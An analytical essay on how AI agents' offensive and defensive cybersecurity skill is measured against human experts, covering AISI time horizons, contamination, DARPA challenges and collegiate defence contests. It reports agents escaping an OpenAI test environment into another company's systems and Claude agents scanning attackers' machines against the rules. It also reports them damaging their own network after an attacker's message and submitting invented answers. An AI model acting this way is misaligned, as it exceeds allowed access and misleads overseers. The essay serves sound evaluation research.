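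Professionals timed on a task generally work until they finish or give up, so a tight token cap on the model makes the comparison uneven. Tokens are also cheap compared with an expert's time. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60.

### AISI's cap and the end of its scale

AISI nevertheless calculates its horizons with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple harness, to keep results comparable between old and new models. It explains that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes means that, with 2.5 million tokens, the model would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the suite. If the slope were 1, the horizon at the 50% success rate Lyptus uses would be 64 minutes.

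The token cap probably makes progress look slower than it is, because newer models benefit more from extra tokens. Even so, the estimated doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. That spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 far exceeded both trends.

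The size of the margin is hard to establish because few tasks in the suite were still difficult for the models. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Under the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. AISI says solve rates without the cap are so high that it can't calculate a horizon.

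For example, suppose the slope in the formula is 1 and a model's true 50% horizon is 80 hours. Its odds on an eight-hour task are 10, so it has a 91% chance of solving one and a 56% chance of solving six in a row. A model with a horizon of 800 hours has a 94% chance of solving all six. Either model could plausibly solve all six, so a perfect score isn't enough to tell them apart. Repeating the attempts helps less than it seems to, since a model that can solve a particular task often solves it every time.

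This measuring scale saturates at its upper end, much as the picoCTF ranking did at its top. METR has the same problem with software tasks. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR gives no precise estimates above that length.

More long tasks would help, but people have to solve them first to establish how long they take. A lab that timed five experts on each of ten two-week tasks would have to pay for 100 weeks of expert work, and models might be able to solve nearly all the new tasks before the experts had finished.

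### Results since May 2026

Most results after the spring compare models with each other or test them on harder targets, without using human solving times. In July, AISI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the leading closed ones. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 solved its tasks about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and got about as far in a simulated network as one released seven months earlier. This comparison needs no human times because the models face the same tasks.

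CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also leaves human time out of its capability scale. A model rated 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If success follows the curve above with a slope of 1, its horizon is also ten times as long, and the horizon doubles about every 120 points. Scores on a scale like this can keep rising beyond the range of the expert timings, but they can't show whether a model is better than a person.

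Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the September results for OpenAI's model on FrontierCyber, a test in which models had to attack real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did much better than its predecessor at every level below Elite. But the older model did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and Astra did better on hard than on medium. These differences between levels may be due to chance, since Irregular presumably has few challenges at each level. If they aren't, the labels don't match how difficult the challenges were for the models. Fitting a time horizon to the first three rows of the GPT-5.6 Sol column would not work, because success barely changes with difficulty and never comes near 50%.

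AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) is the clearest sign of how far models have moved past the timed suites. It reports on a simulated company network, built over five months, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The token count is 29 times the cap in AISI's timed suite, so a test under the cap would probably have missed this ability. (The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, presumably for the fastest run.) The 15.4 hours are the model's running time and can't be compared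 with a horizon measured in human hours. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to reach the same goal, but its longer running time doesn't make it the more capable model.

Some conditions favoured the models. Nobody was defending the network, OpenAI's safeguards were off, and a misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, which gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI still calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since a better harness, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent might have improved it.

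### Scores that are too low

A model can fail a task because it can't solve it, or because the test didn't bring out an ability the model has. The difference between the measured result and the best the model could do is called the elicitation gap.

The best-known example is InterCode-CTF, a 2023 suite of introductory picoCTF challenges. Palisade's better harness raised GPT-4o's solve rate on it from at most 40% to 92%. In odds, that is a rise from 0.67 to 11.5, a factor of 17. If the slope were 1 and the tasks were all about the same length, the horizon would also be 17 times as long. At Lyptus's doubling time for recent models, growth of that size takes almost two years.

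An improvement this large reflects the weakness of the first harness as much as the strength of the second, and the model had plenty of room to improve on the easy challenges. Someone who tunes a harness on a suite for weeks and then reports its score on the same suite may also have added tricks that work only there. The usual precaution is to tune on one set of tasks and report results on another.

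Besides the harness and the budget, several smaller faults make scores too low:

- Some tasks don't work. Peters found that some tasks in existing benchmarks were impossible to solve, and that getting the tests to run properly took most of the project's time.
- Models refuse. DeepSeek's V4-Pro declined some of AISI's tasks, mostly in reverse engineering. The testers got round this by simply asking again a few times, but a suite that allows a single attempt would record each refusal as a lack of skill.
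- One attempt is noisy. In Peters's results the small model o4-mini came out slightly ahead of the larger o3, and the likeliest explanation is luck on a few tasks.

Reading the logs of failed runs is the best way to find such faults. The campus agent's missing display would have appeared in a table of solve rates only as a failure in reverse engineering.

### Scores that are too high

A model that saw a challenge or its published solution in training may reproduce the answer without being able to solve a similar challenge it has never seen, which would overstate its skill. Peters is nearly certain that many tasks from Cybench, InterCode-CTF and the other suites in his study were in the models' training data. He cites analyses in which such exposure raised accuracy by up to 14 percentage points on some tasks and made no difference on others.

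Remembered answers can raise a model's 50% time horizon while lowering its 80% horizon. The model in the earlier example solved 15 of 20 one-hour tasks and five of 20 nine-hour tasks. If it had also seen write-ups for five of the nine-hour tasks it would otherwise have failed, and so solved ten of them, its 50% horizon would jump from three hours to nine. But the curve would be flatter, with a slope of 0.5, and the 80% horizon would fall from 45 minutes to 34.

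OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of exploiting software flaws. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Memory of the older flaws may explain some of the difference, but the newer flaws may also be harder.

Testers can limit prior exposure by keeping their tasks private, as AISI and Irregular do, or by writing new ones, as the campus organisers did. But outsiders can't check private tasks, the human times for them, or whether a challenge closely resembles a public one. A private task also stops being unseen if a transcript of it ends up in training data.

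A model can also look up an answer during the test. Peters caught models searching the web for write-ups several times before restricting their network access. A score that includes those solves measures searching as well as hacking. This is reasonable for some purposes, since professionals search too, but the time a person took without the write-up is a poor yardstick for a model that had it.

Cutting off the web doesn't rule out other shortcuts. The organisers might leave the flag in a file that the agent can read, or the harness might expose the program that checks the answer. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into another company's live systems. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) also discusses the incident. An agent that can do this has shown considerable skill, but its score no longer measures how well it solves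 the original tasks, and testers would have to read the records of each run to find out which flags it had earned.

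## Contests with live opponents and contests for machines only

Some contests include opponents who adapt, unlike fixed suites of challenges or AISI's hardest test, in which nobody defended the network. In 2016 DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran such a contest with only machines as players. The winner then played against human teams.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

More than 100 teams registered for DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas. Each had built a system that played without human help, on computers cut off from the outside. The organisers sent out compiled programs, and the systems had to find flaws in them, write exploits, and patch their own copies. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the final's data, records 96 rounds in a little over nine hours.

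DARPA's broadcast of the event showed two contradictory scoring formulas, so fuzyll (2016), a contest player, reconstructed the rule from the contest documents. For each program in each round,

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability runs from 0 to 1, and falls if the program loses features or uses too many resources. Security is 2 if no rival has broken the program and 1 if one has. Evaluation rises from 1 to 2 with the share of rivals that the system's attack works on. The maximum score is 400 points per program per round.

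Because the terms multiply, a program that stopped working earned nothing, however well the system attacked. Legitimate Business Syndicate's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016), by the group that then ran the DEF CON contest, explains that in this format a program also fails all its checks for one round after a team uploads a patch. If a rival attacks a program in every round and the system has no attack of its own, the unpatched program earns 100 points a round. A patched program earns 0 in the first round and 200 in each later one, so the patch breaks even after two rounds. If no rival is attacking, the same patch loses 200 points and gains nothing.

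The winning system, Mayhem, had to decide when a fix was worth deploying. Brumley (2018) explains in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that a patch slowing a program by more than 5% could be worse than leaving the bug unfixed. Brumley runs ForAllSecure, the company that built Mayhem.

fuzyll used DARPA's data to calculate how a system that never attacked or patched anything would have scored.

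| System | Points |
|---|---|
| Perfect play | 568,800 |
| Mayhem | 270,042 |
| Xandra | 262,036 |
| Hypothetical system that does nothing | 258,500 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 |
| Galactica | 247,534 |
| Jima | 246,437 |
| Crspy | 236,248 |

In the final of DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a system that did nothing would have finished third and won $750,000. Mayhem, the winner, stopped playing for roughly the last 30 rounds because its data was arriving too slowly. In rounds 71 to 94, it scored exactly what the idle system would have.

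The estimate probably slightly overstates how well the idle system would have done. Some attacks may have failed only because every rival had already patched, and those would have worked on an unpatched machine. The idle system's margin over Mechanical Phish was about 4,000 points, so 41 more successful attacks, each on one program in one round, would have dropped it to fourth.

Scores depended on the opponents, because systems lost points only for flaws that rivals found. The final contained 1,422 combinations of program and round. The idle system would have earned 284,400 points if rivals had broken nothing and 142,200 if they had broken everything. It earned 258,500, which implies that rivals had a working attack in 259 cases, or 18%. fuzyll still thought the design was sound, and took the result as a sign of how hard the task was for all seven systems.

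### Mayhem against human teams

The day after the final, the organisers of the DEF CON contest invited Mayhem to play in theirs, which DARPA (2016) expected to last about 48 hours. Mayhem finished last of 15 teams with 72,047 points, 1,321 fewer than the team above it. The winning team, PPP, had 113,555.

Mayhem could take part only because the organisers had rebuilt the human contest in the Cyber Grand Challenge format. fuzyll had objected that this changed the game people had been playing for 11 years. Normally the finalists got software they couldn't study beforehand and a server they could defend in their own way. But the organisers had announced the plan a year earlier, so the human teams had time to prepare, and PPP wrote its own analysis tools for the new platform.

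Mayhem had worse problems. On Vamosi's *The Hacker Mind Podcast*, members of its team and of PPP recall that DARPA's side was so worried about leaks that it didn't share its contest infrastructure, so the DEF CON organisers had to write a replacement that was supposed to behave identically. The organisers had little chance to test the replacement with Mayhem. It swapped the sender and the receiver in the recordings of network traffic, so when PPP attacked Mayhem, the recording showed Mayhem attacking PPP.

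Teams rely on these recordings to learn new attacks from the ones used against them. PPP's human players noticed the mistake and read the recordings the other way round. Mayhem could not interpret them until its team captain, Alex Rebert, spent a night fixing the software. The contest had relaxed its rules to allow such help, so Mayhem was no longer strictly autonomous from then on.

How unfair the wrong documentation was to Mayhem depends on what the comparison is meant to test. If it tests finding and exploiting flaws, the documentation was an equipment fault that made Mayhem's score too low. Coping with such errors is part of the job, though, if the comparison tests playing without help, and the human players managed it.

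The programs also differed. PPP's captain, who had worked on Mayhem too, recalls that the machine contest had around 100 programs, mostly of easy to medium difficulty, while the DEF CON final had a dozen or fewer, all very hard. A system whose strength was speed across many programs lost most of that advantage in the final.

Mayhem still did some things better than the people. George Hotz, a well-known hacker playing for PPP, found a bug that looked very annoying to exploit and was still working on it when Mayhem used it against PPP. Several teams also copied Mayhem's patches, which they trusted more than patches from human rivals, who might have hidden backdoors in them. According to Brumley, who was also PPP's faculty mentor, Mayhem was ahead of some teams on two of the three days. Rebert recalls it being second or third from last for much of the game.

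Mayhem's final score was 63% of PPP's, but the ratio is a poor guide to their relative skill because teams earn points for keeping the original programs running. In the machine-only contest, an idle system would have earned 96% of the winner's points.

Shellphish, which had built Mechanical Phish, came 10th, and Vamosi mentions a 10th-place team that competed alongside its machine from the earlier contest. Rebert points out that it is hard to tell whether the people or the system in such a hybrid team deserve the credit.

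### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's next contest for machines, the AI Cyber Challenge, finished in August 2025. There were again seven finalists, but their systems could now use language models, and the targets were real open-source projects such as curl and Wireshark, with source code provided. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK*, a study of the contest, that the systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each had a budget of $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models.

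The systems earned up to 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to 6 for a patch, with smaller rewards for judging bug reports correctly. A last-minute submission earned half as much as an immediate one. The systems didn't attack each other, but rivals affected the results because the organisers tested every patch against the triggering inputs that all seven teams had found. A patch that fixed only part of a flaw could therefore pass if no team had found an input that triggered the rest.

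According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted (86%) and patched 43 (68%). DARPA originally said there were 70 planted flaws, so some sources still report 77% and 61%. The systems also found 18 real, unplanted flaws.

The percentages combine the findings of seven very unequal systems. Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* lists 393 points for the winner, Team Atlanta, 219 for the runner-up and 10 for the last team. A company that installed one of the systems shouldn't expect it to find 86% of vulnerabilities on its own.

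DARPA also publicised an average cost of about $152 per task. Carney's slides define this as the cost of one success, which could be a triggering input, a patch, a correct judgement on a bug report, or a set of findings correctly grouped together. Several teams could succeed on the same flaw, each in several ways, so $152 is much too low as the cost of finding and fixing a flaw. The seven systems spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 different flaws. That figure is too high as an estimate for one system, because it includes the spending of all seven. Neither figure covers the two years that the teams spent building the systems.

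Performance improved sharply from the 2024 semifinal, when the systems found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. Patching probably improved partly because the final dropped a semifinal rule that a system could submit a patch only for a flaw it had itself proved.

Nobody asked human experts to look for the 63 flaws, so there is no human baseline for the 86%. Professionals given the same code, test programs and 143 hours might have found half of the flaws or all of them. The task was easier in some ways than an ordinary code review, because the organisers modelled most of the flaws on known ones and the flaws could be triggered through the test programs they supplied.

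### Agents that attack and defend at once

Alias Robotics, the maker of CAI, ran what it describes as the first controlled study of AI agents in attack-defence contests. *Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports on 23 matches of 15 minutes each, held on a Hack The Box platform. Both teams in a match got identical vulnerable Linux machines, and each ran two agents, one to attack and one to defend. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, and there were no human teams. A team could earn up to 300 points for stolen flags and up to 200 for keeping its services running.

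The table counts how many of the 46 teams (two per match) managed each task.

| Result | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking agent broke into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28% |
| Defending agent patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54% |
| Patched a flaw and kept services fully available | 11 | 24% |
| Patched, stayed available and kept the opponent out | 7 | 15% |

Defence looks much easier than attack if a single patch counts as success, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.019). If the services must also keep running, defence does slightly worse than attack, but chance could easily explain that gap. Balassone and colleagues conclude that the results challenge the common view that AI favours attackers.

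The study has too little data to show that breaking in and patching without downtime succeed at equal rates. Its interval for the gap runs from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers', so the difference could be chance, but a real gap in either direction is also possible.

The result also depends on how strictly success is defined for each side. The strictest definition requires defenders to meet three conditions at once, while attackers only have to get in. If attackers also had to steal a flag, only 6 of the 46 teams (13%) would have succeeded, about as many as met the strictest definition for defenders. The defending agent also started with full administrator access to its machine, while the attacking agent had only an address.

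The match results show more clearly how careless defence hurt teams. Twelve of the 23 matches were draws, most often with both teams earning the full 200 points for uptime and capturing no flags. The study credits three of the 11 wins to captured flags, but flags decided only one of them. In the other two, both teams had captured one flag, and the winner had kept its services running for longer.

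Of the 21 teams that patched nothing, 14 (67%) kept their services fully available, compared with 11 of the 25 teams (44%) that did patch. Leaving the machine alone was a respectable strategy, as it was in 2016. The defending agents often changed settings that had nothing to do with a flaw, such as those for remote login, and people had to correct them. Judging from the logs, this may explain some of the difference, though machines with more to fix may also have been more fragile to begin with.

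### Claude in the collegiate defence contests

The matches between agents can't show how agents compare with people. The closest thing to a test of that is the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a series of American contests in which student teams run a company-like network while professional hackers supplied by the organisers attack it. The students don't attack each other, and they must complete business tasks, called injects, during the attack.

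Anthropic has entered teams of Claude agents since 2025.

| Contest | Claude's place | Known differences from the student teams |
|---|---|---|
| Western qualifier, February 2025 | 10th of 28 | Attackers targeted Claude less aggressively |
| Western regional, March 2025 | 6th of 9 | No physical devices, such as cameras, to defend |
| Western regional, March 2026 | 5th of 9 | No camera, thermal printer or industrial control panel; 30 to 40 agents |
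| National final, April 2026 | 7th of 11 | Up to 32 agents against teams of eight |

In 2025, Claude failed in some ways that a student would not. Anthropic describes a server that showed an animated aquarium, drawn in text characters, to anyone who logged on. The animation filled Claude's working memory, so the software automatically summarised what had happened and passed the summary to a fresh copy of Claude. That copy had no record that it had been trying to log on, and Claude never got into the server.

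The best account of the 2026 regional is *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (qweary, 2026). qweary, a locksmith, was one of the attackers and had built a set of attacking agents that also ran on Claude. According to qweary, Claude was worse than most of the student teams at keeping services running. By qweary's estimate, it answered more business tasks than all the other teams combined, but the organisers judged more than half of its answers nonsensical, invented or incomplete.

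Claude avoided a good deal of trouble because it didn't have the physical devices. Attackers set off the lights and sirens on the students' control panels at will, and some teams unplugged their panels and accepted the lost points. But the students also had help from AI, because Anthropic had given each team $100 to spend on Claude.

The attackers also found that they could talk to the AI team. Claude had printed them a boastful letter claiming to have caught several of their backdoors, including an account that qweary had planted as a decoy. They wrote back suggesting that it look harder at some of its own services and files. When another attacker then took down the AI team's router, the agents restored the services and began shutting them off again, apparently treating them as compromised. They stopped only after a long disruption. Later the agents scanned the attackers' own computers,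 which the rules forbid, and the organisers had to intervene.

People fall for such tricks as well. At the national final a month later, attackers posed as organisers on a team's internal chat and got a username and password.

Ten student teams that had qualified through the regionals competed in that final. Dakota State University won, and Claude finished ahead of four of the teams. Only the top two teams from the western regional could advance, so a student team in Claude's position would not have qualified, but Anthropic arranged a place for its agents. The Star reports that the agents worked with little help from Anthropic's staff, and concludes that AI can't yet match the country's most promising students. That conclusion is fair for the winners, but not for the four teams that finished behind Claude.

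Whether seventh place is a fair measure depends partly on who was attacking. qweary (2026) explains in *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* that the organisers assigned two to four of the roughly 30 attackers to each team, and that attackers rarely attacked other teams, so each team faced different opponents. Claude faced David Cowen and Evan Anderson, two experienced professionals who left much of the work to Claude Code and sometimes went out for lunch while it kept working. During one lunch, an agent noticed that a defending team had installed new software, so it looked up the default password and broke in.

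qweary was one of four people attacking the team that finished sixth, one place above Claude. Their accepted reports were worth more than 2,500 points, while the team earned fewer than 1,000 from its services. If two attackers had done half as much damage, that team would have been about 1,250 points better off, which is more than its services earned in the whole contest.

This doesn't show that Claude's task was easy. Two veterans directing several agents could be more dangerous than four people, and qweary's group included a newcomer. The attackers' tools were also inconsistent. Claude refused to attack the simulated water treatment plant for several attackers until they explained that it was a simulation. So Anthropic had agents defending one of the networks and had also set limits on the models many of the attackers used.

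### AI in the DEF CON finals

The 2025 DEF CON final had 12 teams and combined attack-defence and king of the hill with LiveCTF, a knockout tournament in which one player from each of two teams races to solve the same challenge. Top players should be able to solve each challenge in about an hour. SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025), a player's account, describes how the team Blue Water won LiveCTF while running an autonomous agent in the background. The agent solved the challenge by itself in three of Blue Water's five matches. In one, the human player kept working on the challenge after the agent had already submitted the flag.

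The team had apparently started around ten agents in parallel. Some players thought this was close to cheating, but the rules allowed it. Carnegie Mellon University, whose players belong to the winning team, MMM, acknowledges that LiveCTF narrowed MMM's early lead in the final. Blue Water finished second.

But LiveCTF is a race between two people on a Jeopardy challenge, and neither can interfere with the other's work. The agent showed that it was fast at short, separate challenges, which was already clear from the online contests. Include Security reported that AI was of little use on most of the other challenges in that final.

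By 2026 every finalist could have been using agents, because the qualifier allowed AI as long as people led the work. The group that had run the final for four years stepped down after 2025, so a change in results from 2025 to 2026 could come from the new organisers as well as from AI.

### Whether the format resists automation

After its run of Jeopardy results in 2025, Alias Robotics urged organisers to move to attack-defence contests. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that these contests test adaptive reasoning and resilience, which they say remain uniquely human "for now".

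Claude's results in the defence contests partly support this. Its agents had trouble keeping services up for two days, and a message from an opponent led them to damage their own network. A Jeopardy-style contest would not have revealed either weakness. The company's own study of attack-defence matches supports the claim much less, because it included no people who could have shown an ability the agents lacked.

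Much of an attack-defence contest is also easy to automate. Teams already use scripts to run their attacks against every opponent in each round. At the 2025 DEF CON final, the SRLabs player's team faced a virtual jukebox that required knowledge of audio modulation, which nobody on the team had. They recorded another team's attack, replayed it against everyone else and collected flags. The rules of that final also made every team's patches public. An agent that can read network traffic can copy attacks and patches too. Mayhem was written to learn from recorded attacks in 2016, but the swapped data stopped it.

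Attack-defence contests are probably harder to saturate than to automate. Many teams can reach the maximum score on a Jeopardy board, but an attack-defence team can always gain by finding something its opponents have missed. This advantage may not last if most teams run the same model. When both sides used Claude Sonnet 4, more than half of the matches ended in a draw.

Nearly all of this evidence, including Claude's seventh place, comes from models released before the summer of 2026. GPT-6 Astra has since taken over AISI's undefended network in every completed run, and a model that can do that might also hold a network for two days.

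### Scores that depend on the opponents

Live opponents make a contest more like real security work. They hide, change their methods after being caught, read the defender's patches and lie. The team that qweary attacked at the national final recovered its network's name service several times after attackers had knocked it out. It was also the first to find malware that the attackers had planted on every team's network, and the only team still running when they activated it. Fixed challenges can't measure that kind of persistence.

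The drawback of live opponents is that a score also depends on how good they are. Alias Robotics' later *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) matched the company's own model, alias1, against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in 20-minute games on ten machines, and counted wins, ties and losses. Such a record shows which model did better in those games, but it can't be compared with the record of a model that played different opponents. A model's record can also get worse without the model changing if its rivals improve.

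A strong new entrant can change the order of the teams it beats. Under the 2019 DEF CON rules, the best attacker and the best defender each earned 400 points, and other teams earned a proportional share. Suppose team A steals 500 flags, the most of any team, and has 50 defence points. Team B steals 250 flags and has 90 defence points, and a third team has the best defence with 100. Leaving out king of the hill, A scores 400 + 200 = 600 and B scores 200 + 360 = 560. If a new team enters with 1,000 stolen flags and 50 defence points, and the other teams' flags and defence points stay the same, the new team scores 600, A falls to 400 and B falls to 460, which puts B ahead of A.

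Now an automated entrant joins and steals 1,000 flags. Everyone else plays exactly as before and the defence points stay the same, but A's attack score falls from 400 to 200 and B's from 200 to 100. As a result, B now beats A by 460 to 400.

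## What a fair comparison has to control for

A Jeopardy challenge is the same whoever the opponents are, but an agent and a human team can attempt the same board under very different conditions. Whether those differences are unfair depends on whether the comparison is meant to show who wins under the same rules, who does more for the same money, or what each side can do at its best.

### Same rules, same money or best effort

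These questions can have different answers even if nobody's skill changes. In an invented example with 20 challenges, people cost $100 an hour.

| Question | People | Agent | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wins a 24-hour contest with no limit on size or spending? | Four people working ten hours each solve 14 | Fifty copies costing $10,000 solve 16 | Agent |
| Who does more for $4,000? | The same four people solve 14 | Twenty copies solve 13 | People |
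| What can each side do at its best? | Twenty specialists with a week solve 19 | More spending never gets it past 17 | People |

The case for holding people and machines to the same rules is that contests have always worked that way. Teams don't lose points for having seventy members or a free weekend. BSidesSF set no limit on team size, so an entrant with fifty agents did nothing wrong there, and organisers who handicapped it would be running a different contest. But rules written for people can miss what matters for software. For example, a limit of four players leaves unclear how many copies of a model may run.

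Debono complains that a Jeopardy ranking increasingly measures token budget and not skill. If so, a fair comparison should give everyone the same budget. A company deciding whether to hire a tester or buy tokens also needs a comparison at equal cost. But human effort is hard to price, since most contestants play for free and professional pay varies a lot between countries. Model prices also keep changing, so a result from March may be wrong by September. And somebody has to decide whether the budget includes building the harness, which took 500 hours for one entry at AI vs. Humans and 17 for another.

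Anthropic's point that adding agents is easier than finding more experts is most convincing when a test is meant to show the best each side can do. A hospital defending its network needs to know what an attacker could send against it, and an attacker with money won't stop at one agent. Limiting the test to one agent would hide the advantage that matters most. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, make a related argument from AISI's experiments, likening testing a model once on a small budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure.

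That argument also applies to people. If the agent gets fifty copies and a harness that took months to build, its opponents should be well-paid specialists with plenty of time, rather than whoever signed up that weekend. Most of the contests in earlier sections made this kind of effort only for the agents.

### New challenges, tools and outside help

New challenges stop a model from getting credit for a solution it remembers, as long as the organisers keep them private until all runs have finished, including later ones with newer models. If the organisers have to use old challenges, they can test for memory by asking the model for the answers without giving it any files or tools. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) did this in *Beyond Success Rate* with a public exercise in investigating a break-in, and some models could still answer a substantial share of the questions.

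Banning models that have seen the answers is much less reliable. CSAW's *Agentic Automated CTF 2025* (2025), the rules of a contest for autonomous agents on 50 published challenges, disqualifies any model trained on leaked solutions. But entrants may use models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose training data they can't inspect, so they could break the rule without knowing it.

Models can also look up answers, and not only in write-ups. NIST found that agents asked to fix a fault in a software library were downloading a newer version in which the fault was already fixed. New challenges mostly prevent this because their solutions aren't online yet, but a model could still find one if a challenge uses real software with a published fix, or if another player posts a solution during the event.

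It is better to send human and machine contestants' web traffic through the same filter than to cut off the web, which would also take away people's manuals. The filter lets through documentation, blocks AI services and known solutions, and records every page.

Both sides also need working tools. The campus agent got stuck on one program because the agent had no display, and a person without a familiar decompiler (which turns compiled code back into readable code) loses hours. Organisers can catch most of these faults by having a person solve every challenge from inside the agent's environment before the event.

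A flag doesn't show whether an agent had human help, such as the hints that moved the campus agent from second place to first. Xi and colleagues therefore require evidence that depends on how a team works. Teams that use a chatbot submit their complete conversations. Teams with an autonomous agent submit its unedited log and all of its code, and may start, stop or watch a run but not change a prompt during it. Teams that mix the two have to show where a person handed work to the agent and where the agent handed it back.

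Repairing a broken environment is a borderline case of helping an entrant. If a firewall blocks a file, as happened to the campus agent, the organisers should fix the problem for every entrant and restart the affected runs. Giving the file to one agent in the middle of a run repairs the environment but also helps that agent.

### People, copies and hours

Organisers can fix the number of people and the number of agents, for example three against three. To find the agent's best performance, they can instead test it at several team sizes and report each result.

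Extra copies of an agent can work on different challenges, which mostly saves time, or on the same one, which gives the agent more chances to solve it. In the second case, it matters whether several attempts do better than one longer attempt with the same total tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed budget between separate attempts helped least on tasks where the agent's work changes a lasting environment, such as files on a computer. Most capture-the-flag challenges are of this kind, so one long attempt may work better, although this part of their study left out the security tasks.

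Some ways of measuring time favour one side. Measuring from the start of the contest penalises entrants that start late. Anthropic calculated that Claude would have placed 22nd instead of 30th at AI vs. Humans without its late start. Timing each challenge from when a player opens it removes that problem, but still counts breaks and leaves out everyone who failed to solve the challenge.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* added up each agent's time to the first solve of each challenge, counting its whole time budget for each challenge it failed. That total is a good measure of an agent's work, but it can't be compared with a human team's 24 hours on the clock, during which several people worked at once and presumably slept. The fix is to record when each person and agent starts and stops on every challenge, solved or not, and to report both elapsed time and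 total hours worked.

### Tokens and money

Kassianik and colleagues ran models three times on each of the 39 challenges in the public suite Cybench and capped spending on every attempt. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Cap per attempt | Solved | Attempts refused | Cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | 7 of 117 | $1.16 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | 0 of 117 | $1.45 |
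| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | 0 of 117 | $1.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | 5 of 117 | $3.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 9.4% | 106 of 117 | $0.42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $2.10 | 0% | 117 of 117 | none solved |

DeepSeek's model either ties with Opus 4.8 or beats it by ten points, depending on the spending cap. Both DeepSeek rows come from the same runs at the higher cap. For the lower cap, the researchers counted the challenges the model had solved before spending 80 cents. The same method can give results for a whole range of lower caps without paying for more runs. It works best if the agent isn't told its budget, as in this study, because an agent told it had 80 cents might work differently.

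GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solve although it solved almost nothing, because it refused most attempts immediately and those attempts cost very little. Refusals should therefore be reported separately. They count as failures in a test of what customers can do with the product, but they hide what the model can do at its best. Measuring that requires access with the safeguards off, which AISI had for its hardest test.

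A comparison should report models' results over a range of token budgets, and people's results over a range of hours, because no single budget is obviously the right one. McFadyen and colleagues studied ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, and all ten were still improving when they reached the limit. By contrast, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that two unnamed models had nearly all their successes on InterCode-CTF within 2.5 million tokens, and raising the limit to five million added almost nothing. Those tasks were easier, and the models may have been weaker at using a long run.

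### Attempts and the choice of the best run

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 20 challenges on every attempt, and it attempts the full set ten times. Its average score is 10. Its best run will score about 13 by luck. If a challenge counts as solved whenever any of the ten runs solved it, the agent will almost certainly get all 20. Each number is correct, but only the average is the score a person should expect from running the agent once.

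Counting any success in ten runs is reasonable in a real contest, where the website confirms correct flags and usually doesn't penalize wrong ones, but the entrant should report the cost of all ten. Picking the best run after the fact is harder to defend, because nobody can know in advance which run that will be. McFadyen and colleagues use a sensible compromise in which a model "unlocks" a task only if at least two of five separate runs solve it, so a single lucky run doesn't count.

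Developers can also pick the best moment within a run to report. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026), a later paper about CAI, gives the agent's peak rank at Cyber Apocalypse but not its final rank.

The number of guesses allowed also affects the comparison. Kassianik and colleagues allowed three flag submissions per attempt, and McFadyen and colleagues up to 999. An agent guesses much faster than a person, so a generous limit mostly helps the agent. Evaluators can address this by fixing the number of runs and guesses and the finishing time in advance, and by reporting every run.

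### Who the people are

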